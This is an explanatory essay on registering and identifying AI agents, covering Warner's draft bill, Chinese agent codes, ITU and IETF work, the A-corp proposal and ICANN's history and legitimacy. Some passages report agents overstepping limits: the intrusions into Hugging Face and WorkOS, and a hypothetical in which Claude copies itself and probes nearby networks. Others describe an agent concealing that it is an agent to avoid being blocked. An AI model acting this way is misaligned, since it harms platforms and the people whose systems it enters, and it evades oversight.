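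In return, the agent can manage the user's purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as the user. It must protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, record its actions in real time and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract can waive these duties. When the FTC sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation, so a leak that exposed 40,000 users would count as 40,000 violations.

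The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agents broke these duties. A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly helped with fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. If the platform refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could then appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it. The draft leaves the FTC to write the procedure for deregistering providers.

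CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* makes the list sound more selective than it may be. The draft bill lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and gives the agency or an approved certification body up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Unless the FTC's rules closed this gap, a dishonest provider might operate for months before anyone checked. A certification body must not be owned by one provider or platform, or earn most of its revenue from one, but a body that drew its revenue equally from three agent companies would qualify.

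Even so, the power to deregister makes Warner's register a stronger check than ANS. It wouldn't have caught the travel swindler, though. It would list the provider of the family's own assistant, if that assistant used large platforms, but not the provider of the agency's agent, which acts for a seller. It also wouldn't have covered the agents that entered Hugging Face and WorkOS, because they were not acting for consumers on large platforms.

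Some consumer agents could probably avoid registration as well. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner's bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such an agent can use the same interface as a person, where the platform does not check for agent registration.

The bill also leaves much of the remedy to other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does not settle whether the agent has bound the user to the booking, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider should share the loss if the agent exceeded its instructions. A register would help the user find the provider, but a court would still have to decide who owes whom. Hawley's proposal addresses liability more directly, at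 least for attacks.

When Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, he cited the Hugging Face intrusion, for which OpenAI accepted responsibility the same day. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation as S. 5051 and appears to have gone no further. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

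### One agent in three countries

Suppose a company in Shenzhen registers an agent under the Chinese standard and runs it on rented servers in Germany. The agent takes a deposit from a family in Brazil for a hotel room that does not exist. Chinese officials can look up the company that registered the agent, German police can seize the servers, and a Brazilian court can hear the family's claim, but no single country can do all three. And the registration does not protect the family unless their assistant or bank can check a Chinese credential.

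A country with a large market can put some pressure on foreign owners. Warner's draft does not require a provider to be American, and losing access to every large US platform would hurt a foreign company even if the FTC could not collect a fine. SESEC expects mandatory codes in China to affect market access too, because every agent operating there might need one. A small country has much less leverage, so its residents depend on help from the place where the agent is registered.

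That help could come through mutual recognition, in which each country keeps its own register and accepts entries in the others'. The European Union does this for people. Under a 2014 regulation, member states must accept one another's approved electronic identities for many online public services, and a state that fails in certain duties when issuing them can be liable for the damage. But EU members share a legislature and a court that can enforce the arrangement.

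China and the United States would first have to agree on what an entry means, because a Chinese code identifies one agent, while an FTC entry would identify a provider that might run thousands. A shop in Shanghai could use the FTC's list to check that an American company existed, but not that the agent contacting the shop belonged to that company. An American platform could identify a Chinese agent by its code, but wouldn't know whether the agent's provider had accepted Warner's duties to users.

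The number of agreements is another obstacle. If *n* countries negotiate in pairs, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 18,721 for the 194 member states of the ITU. A common agreement would avoid this, but every member would rely on the least carefully run register in the group. Shipping has had this problem for decades, because shipowners can often register vessels in countries with light rules and little other connection to the ship.

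A treaty could set minimum checks and oblige countries to answer one another's requests. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already does part of this for evidence. Its members must be able to preserve computer data at another member's request, and they keep a 24-hour contact point. Brazil and Germany are members and China is not, so Brazilian police could use the convention to seek the server logs in Germany but would need another way to get the company's records in Shenzhen.

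A permanent treaty body could go further and rule on disputes between registries, for example when Brazil wants an agent delisted and China refuses. It is probably the only one of these options that could give the family an answer in that case. It is also the hardest to create, because governments would have to accept its rulings against their own companies.

A technical standard requires much less of governments. In July the ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with its first two meetings planned for Paris in November and Geneva in January 2027. The group is to work on common definitions, designs for identity and discovery, and credentials that work across systems. It reports to the ITU's experts on security standards. A focus group does preparatory work, and even a finished ITU standard is normally voluntary unless a country writes it into law.

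The ITU does a similar job for telephone numbers. It assigns each country a code, such as 55 for Brazil, and the country organises the numbers under that code. Agent identifiers could also carry a national prefix, so that a bank's software could look up an agent in the right register. Countries could adopt this without agreeing about liability or privacy. But fraudsters also have valid telephone numbers, and a common format for agent identifiers would not make Chinese officials tell a Brazilian court which company is behind an agent.

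China has a head start in the contest over the format. It has published an English version of its standard, plans Russian and Arabic ones, and wants to promote the system with ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, according to 每经网. SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will later take its protocols to the ITU and other international standards bodies. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could split the world of agents, and suggests that the two countries at least agree on basics such as logs, permissions and traceability. That seems more realistic than a single register. A log that both German and Chinese investigators could read would already help the family in Brazil.

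Neither of two recent diplomatic efforts on AI obliges a country to keep a register of agents or to recognise anyone else's. The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, with its first meeting due in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views and experience, but it has no power to make binding rules. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 produced a voluntary declaration.

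### How to test cooperation between registers

China is still running pilots and Warner's bill is in committee, so there are no two mature national registers to compare. If China takes its codes to South-East Asia, a joint trial there could provide the first real evidence. The organisers could register a test agent in one country, run it in another, and have someone in a third report a staged fraud. That person should have only what a real victim would have, such as the agent's identifier and a receipt.

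The organisers should measure how long that person takes to reach a company that a court could summon. Hugging Face got its answer within a week without a registry, so an official system that took three weeks would be hard to defend. The organisers should also suspend the agent in its home country and time how long banks and shops elsewhere keep accepting it.

A single success would prove little. If 59 randomly chosen test reports in a row reached the right company, observers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%, because a system that failed 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59. That result would apply only to cases like those in the trial, and staged frauds would not embarrass any company or government. A harder test would be a real complaint against a large company that its home government wants to protect. An equally important test would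 be a government's request that its neighbours block an agent because the agent's owner publishes criticism of that government. Registers that worked well together would have to act on the complaint and be able to refuse the blocking request.

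## The case that naming is the wrong model

The plans from domain companies and governments differ on who should keep the list of agents, but nearly all treat an agent as something that can be listed, like a domain name or a car. Some people with long experience of ICANN think the comparison with names is a mistake. Charles Mok argues that AI lacks the special need for a single coordinator that names had. Sophia Bekele argues that ICANN never had the powers the job requires, and that its record rules it out as a template.

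### Why names needed one coordinator

Mok is a research scholar at Stanford who once chaired ICANN's body for ordinary internet users in Asia and the Pacific. He set out his view in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, answering 21 questions that Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant and veteran of internet governance working groups, had put to readers on the same site in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. McElroy based one question on the premise that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas "AI has no root".

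Possible domain names are practically unlimited, but each name must lead to one place, so somebody has to record who holds each name and can charge for it. Those fees support ICANN and the open meetings where people argue about its policies. Mok thinks this worked because people at the time wanted "one world, one Internet". He doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Users and most governments want competing systems to choose from. People tend to associate national control of the internet with shutdowns, but most countries see an AI of their own as protection for their language and autonomy.

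This is convincing about AI models but less so about agent registries, because an identifier has to be unique no matter how many companies make the agents. Uniqueness doesn't require a coordinator, though. If a billion agents each picked an identifier at random from the 3.76 × 10²⁵ in Christopher Drake's scheme, and nobody checked for duplicates, the chance that any two would match is about 1 in 75 million (roughly *n*²/(2*N*), for *n* agents and *N* possible identifiers). Nobody would compete for a particular one of these identifiers, which are strings of twenty random consonants. Names need a coordinator because people want the same ones, as with the ten companies that want .agent.

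Several registries could therefore coexist, each with its own prefix, and Mok's argument counts only against a single global registry. Drake wants a single operator for a different reason, which is to stop a fraudster from enrolling twice with the same chip.

Registration fees would be harder to replace. Registrants pay them every year because they want to keep a particular name. Random codes have no such appeal, so a registry that issued them would probably need a compulsory fee or the support of the companies whose agents it listed.

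### What Bekele would build instead

Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa and won an Independent Review against ICANN. She answered Mok in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She writes that ICANN "coordinates the address book" and was right not to tell people what to put in their letters. But she argues that AI affects jobs, elections and wars, and that a body whose mandate stops at the address book can't deal with those effects. She also thinks ICANN's record disqualifies it, chiefly because companies that won Independent Reviews often got no useful remedy.

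She would accept either a new institution or a capable existing one, and sets four requirements:

- It must be able to examine misconduct wherever it occurs, and not only the decisions of a board.
- Its rules must anticipate procedural traps. Bekele's own evidence never reached a trial, because her lawyers had told the arbitrators that the company had no other forum and a court later held the company to that.
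- Documented evidence of misconduct must survive even when a court closes the case.
- The Global South must help to write the rules.

Mok replied in a comment on 7 March 2026 that Bekele had misread him. He said he had been arguing against using ICANN as a model, and that the one lesson he would apply was that AI governance should involve more than companies and governments. Five days later Bekele quoted his July 2024 post describing ICANN as "another potential model". Mok had suggested the idea once, then, but by 2026 neither of them wanted to copy ICANN. They still disagree about how valuable its openness was. Mok points out that civil society at least had a place in ICANN from the beginning, whereas Bekele thinks the system excluded people even when they won.

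Bekele's requirements mostly concern how an institution treats people who complain about it. They would suit a land registry or a football federation equally well, and a new agent registry could adopt all four and still copy ICANN's division of work between registries and registrars. Her point about the mandate is more specific to names, and it leads to the three differences that matter most for an agent registry. One agent can turn into many, and an agent can work perfectly well without a registry entry. People also want an agent registry because of what agents do, which is not why they wanted the DNS.

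### How many agents to register

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household in 2030 that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on an OpenAI model, and a group of small, cheap agents based on the open model Qwen examines nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the house because its traffic has been passing through a defense contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and the approval came from a version of Claude that nobody admits to running.

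It's hard to say how many agents the household should have registered. It could be one, because the copies of Claude shared a task, or eighteen, or several dozen if the other companies' models count too. Domain names don't raise this problem, since example.org remains one name however many servers use it. An agent's owner can quickly copy it, or replace its model, instructions and memory one after another until nothing remains of the agent that was registered. Observing the agents doesn't settle the count either, because two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

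ANS handles updates by making the owner register each new version, which would be clumsy for seventeen copies that last twenty minutes. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identifiers that can record which agent descended from which and that work for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years". Their proposals draw on an August workshop of 25 specialists.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with consistent goals, so that the law can deter the agent itself. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes.

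They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identity is difficult. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the authorities have to punish both. Copies of an AI could resemble the twins in either case, and if a register listed them wrongly, its penalties would fall on the wrong target.

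Arbel and colleagues propose registering legal entities that are accountable for agents, instead of trying to count the agents themselves. They call such an entity an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable humans own it and AIs run it. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. The AI in charge holds a master key that lets it issue limited tokens to other agents. One copy of Claude might receive a token to inspect network settings, and another a token to spend up to $100.

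When one of these agents places an order, the seller's software checks the signature on the agent's token against the A-corp's public key in the registry, and checks that the token covers the purchase. The seller doesn't need to know how many agents are at work. If the household's agents had operated this way, the FBI could have traced the token that authorised the connection back to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp could not have pleaded that a sub-agent exceeded its orders, because the law would not recognise any separate actor below the A-corp.

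The register would then grow with the number of businesses that use agents, which is far more manageable than the number of agents. Warner's draft bill, which registers providers, and DNSid, which traces every agent to a registrant, already partly take this approach.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to produce thick identity as well. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so an AI that controls an A-corp has a motive to share its keys only with agents with the same goals. An A-corp that shared its keys with the wrong agents would lose its assets in lawsuits or infighting and go out of business. The survivors would behave more or less like single agents that respond to the threat of a fine.

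That part of the proposal is speculative. It also wouldn't deter the travel swindler, who could set up an A-corp to collect deposits for a month and wouldn't mind if it then failed. Identifying the human owner is more useful, and it doesn't depend on any theory about AIs' goals. An ordinary company with a key in a public register could probably identify the owner too.

The swindler's victims also need somebody who can pay them. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owner of an A-corp would normally risk only the money in it. If the swindler's A-corp held €100 when the family sued for its €2,000, the family would have to persuade a court to make the owner pay personally. The law allows this in cases of fraud or inadequate capital, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to allow it readily. Hadfield and colleagues are warier, pointing out that existing law can already hold companies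 to account for their agents and that legal personhood could help owners push liability onto an agent. Requiring a minimum level of capital or insurance would help the family more than the entry in the register.

Legislators have taken up the idea quickly. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei along these lines, and a proposal in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

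### A register that exists because of conduct

A domain name registry operator mostly decides questions with clear answers, such as whether a name is free and whether its holder has renewed it. ICANN has largely avoided regulating how people use their names, with some exceptions. Since 2024, for example, its contracts have required registries and registrars to act against phishing, malware and a few similar abuses.

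An agent registry would receive complaints about conduct from its first day. The family says that the booking agent took their deposit and vanished. The agency might say that the family's own assistant booked the wrong hotel and then cancelled. Someone has to review both agents' logs and hear both sides. CircleID's McElroy asks how AI bodies can avoid becoming proxies for disputes about content and politics, as in his view technical coordinators always do. Handling disputes would hardly be a departure from an agent registry's purpose, since disputes about behavior are the reason for having one.

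How much this matters depends on how the registry handles complaints. Police and courts use a vehicle register to find out whose car was in a crash, but they decide for themselves who caused it. An agent registry could likewise limit itself to attribution and delist an agent only when a court ordered it to. A narrow mandate like ICANN's would then be an advantage, and Bekele's objection would be much weaker.

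Naming is a weaker model if the registry can delist agents on its own judgment. The registry would then need investigators and standards of evidence, and experience with coordinating names offers little help with either. It would also need a way to correct its mistakes. There would still be pressure to give it that power, because an agent can take deposits from a thousand families in an afternoon, possibly months before a court hears any of their claims.

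### Turning away agents without an entry

A website with no name in the root is very hard to find. Its numerical address may still work, but few people would type it. Nobody has to enforce registration, because a browser that looks up a missing name gets no address and stops.

An agent needs the addresses of other people's computers to contact them, but they don't need its name to receive its requests. At a July meeting in Vienna, developer Steven Mih said that many agents have no domain name, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Mark Datysgeld, in a comment under McElroy's article, adds that anyone can copy an open AI model, retrain it and run it on a home graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. He concludes that AI has no chokepoint like the DNS root, although governments can put pressure on suppliers of computing power and on large platforms.

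Relying parties would therefore have to choose to do what the DNS does automatically. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the way browsers check certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate with a chain of signatures. The browser checks whether the chain leads to an authority on a list kept by the maker of the browser or operating system. If it doesn't, the browser shows a warning that frightens most visitors away.

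No law obliges a website to meet Chrome's requirements, but a business that wants visitors has to. The authorities that issue certificates are under the same pressure. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after a series of compliance failures. Banks and shops could put similar pressure on agents and their registries if enough of them refused the same agents or registries.

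The comparison fails in one important way. Every secure website is expected to have a certificate, so a missing one is suspicious. A shop could not treat a missing registry credential the same way, because human customers would not have one either, and an agent that presents no credential can look like one of them.

Amazon has found this hard to deal with. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon's servers receive requests only from the user's browser. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a short text that identifies the browser. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have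 let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon alleged that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The federal appeals court for the western states vacated the injunction on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the court held the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges limited the ruling to that design and left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, so the ruling may not be final.

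If Amazon can't reliably spot an agent that hides what it is, a small shop has little chance. The shop could ask every customer to prove they are human, but many would go elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create this kind of friction for people. Arbel and colleagues promise that their system would put no new burden on humans who act for themselves. That would be hard to guarantee, because an agent can exploit any exemption for humans by posing as a human.

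Refusing unregistered agents should work best where businesses already identify every customer. A bank asks each new customer for identity documents, so an agent gains nothing by hiding that it is an agent. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks on agents that want to open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. In those fields, a registry could become nearly as hard to avoid as the DNS root.

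Elsewhere, businesses will turn away unregistered agents only if doing so is profitable. Suppose the wholesaler from the laptop fraud makes €2,000 on an order of forty machines that cost it €38,000. On average, it still profits from selling to unregistered agents on credit as long as fewer than 5% of them fail to pay. A shop that takes payment in advance has even less reason to turn them away. Neither calculation includes the harm an agent may do to others. *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes the broader argument that companies have good reason to build tools that help agents deal with other parties, but less reason to build tools that manage risks to society, because customers don't choose products on that basis.

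Some people never get the chance to refuse. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. They also expect some agents to present forged credentials and some businesses to prefer not to ask. A seller of illegal goods wants no record of the buyer, and even an honest platform may find it cheaper not to know.

They conclude that the law should eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to present a valid credential, and require businesses that deal with those agents to check it. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Legislators could start with finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

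This again relies on the state, but its job is easier than tracking down every unregistered agent, because banks and shops have premises and licences and a government knows where to find them. China could go further if it made its agent codes mandatory. Even a strict law would leave some ways around it. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary finance may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment.

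### The engineers choose a smaller problem

Shops and banks can refuse unregistered agents efficiently only if their software can read a common credential. The IETF now has a working group on agents, known as DAWN, but its first task is to standardise how software finds an agent and learns how to connect to it. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), had been approved by 22 October. It excludes the management of agents' identities, methods for deciding whom to trust, and search across the wider internet from the initial phase, though a later charter may add them.

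The engineers had argued about these limits at the Vienna meeting. According to the IETF's minutes, Muhammad Usama Sardar objected that it made little sense to leave trust out when some of the agents people discover could be malicious. Eric Rescorla complained that the group planned to solve only the part that was "really easy". Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote the DNSid draft, wanted the group, before it began work on a protocol, to state which identity and accountability properties it was relying on. But Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable, and Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the session, insisted that a narrow scope gave the group its best chance of finishing anything.

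Vyncke was probably right about the engineering. The charter covers agents on a local network, inside one organisation, or between parties that already trust each other. A standard for those settings would be useful, but it would not help a bank decide whether to deal with an agent from a company the bank has never heard of.

For now, a bank that wants to refuse unregistered agents has to decide for itself which registries to trust, much as browser makers do with certificate authorities. If a few large banks and platforms chose the same registry, that registry would gain the licensing power that GoDaddy's badge could acquire, and its rules would bind agents' owners around the world.

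## Who gives the governor of a registry its authority

If a few large banks insisted on credentials from one registry, an owner in Nairobi or Lima whose agent was delisted could fairly ask who gave that registry the right to decide. People have been asking the same about ICANN since before it was founded. Legitimacy means the grounds on which people bound by a body's decisions accept its right to make them. ICANN lacked the usual grounds, since no legislature created it and no treaty backs it. People have proposed that its authority should come from the US government, internet users, all governments together, or the groups that take part in its work.

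### Washington asks for a corporation

Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept the internet's lists of names and numbers under US defense research contracts. By the mid-1990s, the company Network Solutions sold domain names and maintained the root under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. Trademark owners, foreign governments and would-be competitors wanted changes, but it was unclear who had the authority to make them.

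Engineers made the first attempt in 1996, when Postel's office and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports technical standards, organised a committee that included two UN agencies. It proposed seven new domain endings, a consortium of registrars to sell names in them, and a policy council with seats for different interests. Businesses complained that engineers dominated the process, and important groups stayed outside it. Other people had started their own roots, such as AlterNIC and name.space. These worked, but only a fraction of internet users could look up the names in them.

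NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) recounts these attempts and sets out the US government's own plan. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, wanted a private non-profit corporation with an international board to take over the system. Neither national governments acting as sovereigns nor bodies such as the UN would take part in managing it. The US government would withdraw by 30 September 2000 at the latest, provided the corporation was stable.

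NTIA had received more than 650 comments on an earlier draft of its policy statement, and almost all the commenters favoured a new corporation. But these were people who already followed the subject, and NTIA acknowledged that the statement did not have "the force and effect of law". ICANN's founders incorporated it that autumn, and the Commerce Department lent it authority over the DNS through contracts.

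In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (2000), the law professor Michael Froomkin argued that the Commerce Department's arrangement with ICANN was illegal whichever of them was really making the decisions. A federal agency that makes rules must normally publish a proposal, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. In his view, if the department was making ICANN's decisions, it was evading those duties. If ICANN was making them independently, the department had handed public power to a private group, which he believed the Constitution forbids. Congress had passed no law authorising either arrangement.

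Froomkin also compared ICANN with other private bodies. Shareholders and competitors keep a company in check, and many non-profits have members who can legally challenge misconduct. ICANN had no shareholders or competitors, and had taken steps to deny its members that power. Only the Commerce Department could really hold it to account, and the department wanted to declare its policy a success.

No court struck down the arrangement on these grounds, and the government's plan worked in practice. The root stayed intact, and ICANN pushed Network Solutions to let other registrars compete. But Froomkin's objection would apply to agents if a regulator told banks to deal only with agents in a "recognised" private registry and let that registry write the conditions for entry. An agent's owner could challenge a regulation in court, but might find nobody to sue over a condition that the regulator had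 never formally adopted.

### The election of 2000

The US plan also called for representation. Sound and "widely accepted policies" would depend on input from internet users, according to the plan's wording in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Principles of the White Paper*. ICANN's original design gave individual users nine of the nineteen board seats, and in October 2000 ICANN held an online election for five of those nine, one for each region of the world.

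Anyone with an e-mail address and a verifiable postal address could join for free. ICANN mailed a PIN to each applicant, who used it to activate the membership. Voters ranked the candidates, and if nobody had a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest votes was eliminated and those votes went to the voters' next choices.

ICANN had expected about 10,000 registrations. By the end of July it had 158,000, as Afzali reported in *ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* (2000). About 76,000 people became members, and ICANN announced that 34,035 of them had voted. A turnout of nearly 45% was impressive for a private election, but the world then had more than 300 million internet users, so only about one in ten thousand had voted.

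In its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, the Carter Center, which normally observes national elections, considered ICANN's election largely open, competitive and transparent. But ICANN's server had been so hard to reach late in the registration period that an unknown number of people could not sign up. The center also found it virtually impossible to assess whether the list of voters was sound or the PINs were secure.

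Africa had 130 voters and the Asia-Pacific region had 17,745. Each region elected one director, so an African vote carried about 136 times as much weight. The committee that designed the election accepted this kind of imbalance because a single worldwide ballot would probably have left Africa and Latin America with no seats. Defining a fair electorate would be even harder for an agent registry. If each agent had a vote, an owner could create ten thousand voters in an afternoon. Giving each owner one vote instead would exclude people who don't own agents but encounter them and sometimes lose money to them.

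The voters chose two of ICANN's critics. Internet News' *ICANN Names Names* reports that Karl Auerbach, who won in North America, had accused ICANN of colluding with special interests. Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, won in Europe. Auerbach later had to sue ICANN to inspect its corporate records, and he won the case in 2002.

In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that a self-selected pool of unknown voters could not make the board representative of the public, and he wanted governments to play a larger part. The next month, the board decided not to hold another online election. It adopted new bylaws that year, under which a nominating committee chooses eight directors and ordinary users have an advisory committee.

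Lynn's worry about unknown voters was reasonable, since the Carter Center could not check the voter list either. But the center had treated the election as an experiment whose lessons would help the next one. ICANN ended the experiment after voters elected two of ICANN's opponents to its board, which made the decision look self-serving even to people who shared Lynn's doubts.

### Governments ask for control

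In 2003, three years after its deadline for withdrawing, the United States still oversaw the root zone, and the Commerce Department had to approve every change to it. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005, China, Brazil and several other countries objected. They argued that if any government had power over a list the whole world used, all governments should share that power.

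The Geneva meeting could not agree and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. In mid-2005 the group proposed four models, three of which included a new intergovernmental body. The United States announced that it would keep its role in overseeing the root of the domain name system. That September the European Union, which had been closer to the American position, also called for a new arrangement.

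The compromise in Tunis left ICANN and the American role as they were. Governments agreed in principle that they should all have an equal role in international internet governance, and promised "enhanced cooperation" without defining it. They also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting for governments, companies and civil society that makes no binding decisions. The countries that wanted more change had a strong argument about fairness but very little leverage, because the existing root worked and starting another might have cut their own citizens off from part of the internet.

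Governments advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which has more than 180 members. The committee advises on public policy, especially where ICANN's work touches on national laws or international agreements. The board must take all its advice into account, and advice adopted by consensus has extra force. Consensus means general agreement with no formal objection, so a single government can prevent it.

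Rejecting consensus advice takes the votes of at least 60% of the board, or ten of its sixteen voting directors. The board and the committee must then try in good faith to find a solution that both can accept. If they fail, the board can still act against the advice, but it must state its reasons. Before 2016 a simple majority was enough, which meant nine votes if everyone voted, so the requirement rose by only one vote after years of argument. An earlier proposal for a two-thirds threshold would have raised it to eleven.

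In practice governments' advice carries more weight than this suggests, because a board that rejects it has to explain itself in public to those governments, which also make laws. Applicants for .africa and .amazon later took ICANN to arbitration over how it had handled governments' objections.

### The United States lets go

In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it was ready to give up its role. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, nine months earlier, had made that role harder to defend abroad. The department required any plan to have broad support, keep the DNS secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that depended on it, and keep the internet open. It would not accept a replacement run by governments.

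While ICANN ran the root under a government contract, the Commerce Department could have given the work to somebody else. The people who worked on the plan had to replace that safeguard as well as the overseer, and ICANN's participants spent two years designing a substitute. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it. The contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016, exactly sixteen years after NTIA's original deadline.

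The substitute is the Empowered Community, an association under California law with five members. Three are the ICANN bodies that deal with generic names, country-code names and internet addresses, and the other two are the users' advisory committee and the Governmental Advisory Committee. Acting together, they can dismiss a director or the whole board, reject a budget or strategic plan, and take the board to an Independent Review. ICANN can't change its most important bylaws without their approval. Because the community formally appoints the directors, it could ask a California court to enforce its right to remove them.

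Most of these powers are hard to use. Four of the five members must be in favour of recalling the whole board, so two can block a recall by abstaining. The community has never recalled a board. The threat of recall may still make directors more careful, though it is difficult to know how much.

This partly answers Froomkin's complaint that ICANN was accountable only to the Commerce Department. But the new powers belong to groups that were already inside ICANN. The users' committee is supposed to represent the customer whom the bookshop cheated, who has almost certainly never heard of it. Some insiders are dissatisfied too. After ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported that participants still questioned whether ICANN's accountability mechanisms reflected their interests and whether its internal reviews changed anything.

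### Who trusts ICANN

Surveys can help show whether people accept ICANN's authority. In interviews in 2018 and 2019 for *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), the political scientists Jongen and Scholte asked 529 people involved in internet governance how much confidence they had in ICANN, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Of these people, 467 were ICANN insiders, and the other 62 regularly attended the IGF but did not take part in ICANN.

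| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| ICANN board | 30 | 3.00 |
| Other participants in ICANN | 305 | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 2.18 |

The staff and board can be expected to think well of ICANN, so the more useful figure is the 2.45 from people who give up their time to argue about its policies. That is about halfway between "moderate" and "high". Their views varied less by background than Jongen and Scholte had expected. Participants from governments, which have a secondary role in ICANN, averaged 2.58, compared with 2.45 for the domain name industry. Insiders from sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 and those from Europe 2.42.

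Two facts make it less certain that ICANN has won over people with little power in it. People who gave up on ICANN and stopped coming were not among the insiders, and ICANN has spent a good deal on helping people from under-represented regions take part.

Jongen and Scholte also report a separate survey of people whom ICANN had not tried to win over. It covered 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society, in six countries and in international organisations. Of these, 49.7% did not know what they thought of ICANN or did not answer. The rest gave it an average of 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization and well behind the World Health Organization. South African leaders averaged 1.29 and American leaders 1.93. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public, because so few people know that ICANN exists.

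The insiders also had much more confidence in ICANN than in the ITU, which they rated 1.50 on average. That doesn't show that an ITU agency would be a poor choice to govern agents. People who prefer rule by governments are less likely to spend their careers at ICANN, and 28% of those asked felt they knew too little about the ITU to judge it.

### The UN review of 2025 and the applicants of 2026

The countries that wanted more control had another chance in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly completed its review of the twenty years since Tunis. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), the assembly made the IGF a permanent part of the UN system and reaffirmed the definition of internet governance that governments accepted in 2005. That definition gives roles to governments, companies and civil society.

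DENIC, which runs Germany's .de ending, adds that several governments had pressed since 2005 for a separate intergovernmental track and failed each time. The 2025 text gives governments an important part in the IGF's discussions and calls for them to talk more with everyone else. ICANN's supporters have good reason to be pleased that, after two decades of complaints, the world's governments again declined to replace the system. But a government may leave ICANN alone because the alternatives look worse, or because it can't agree with other governments on a replacement.

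The latest round of new domain endings shows how unevenly the world takes part. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) count 481 applicants:

| Region | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 198 | 41.2% |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 156 | 32.4% |
| Europe | 111 | 23.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 9 | 1.9% |
| Africa | 7 | 1.5% |

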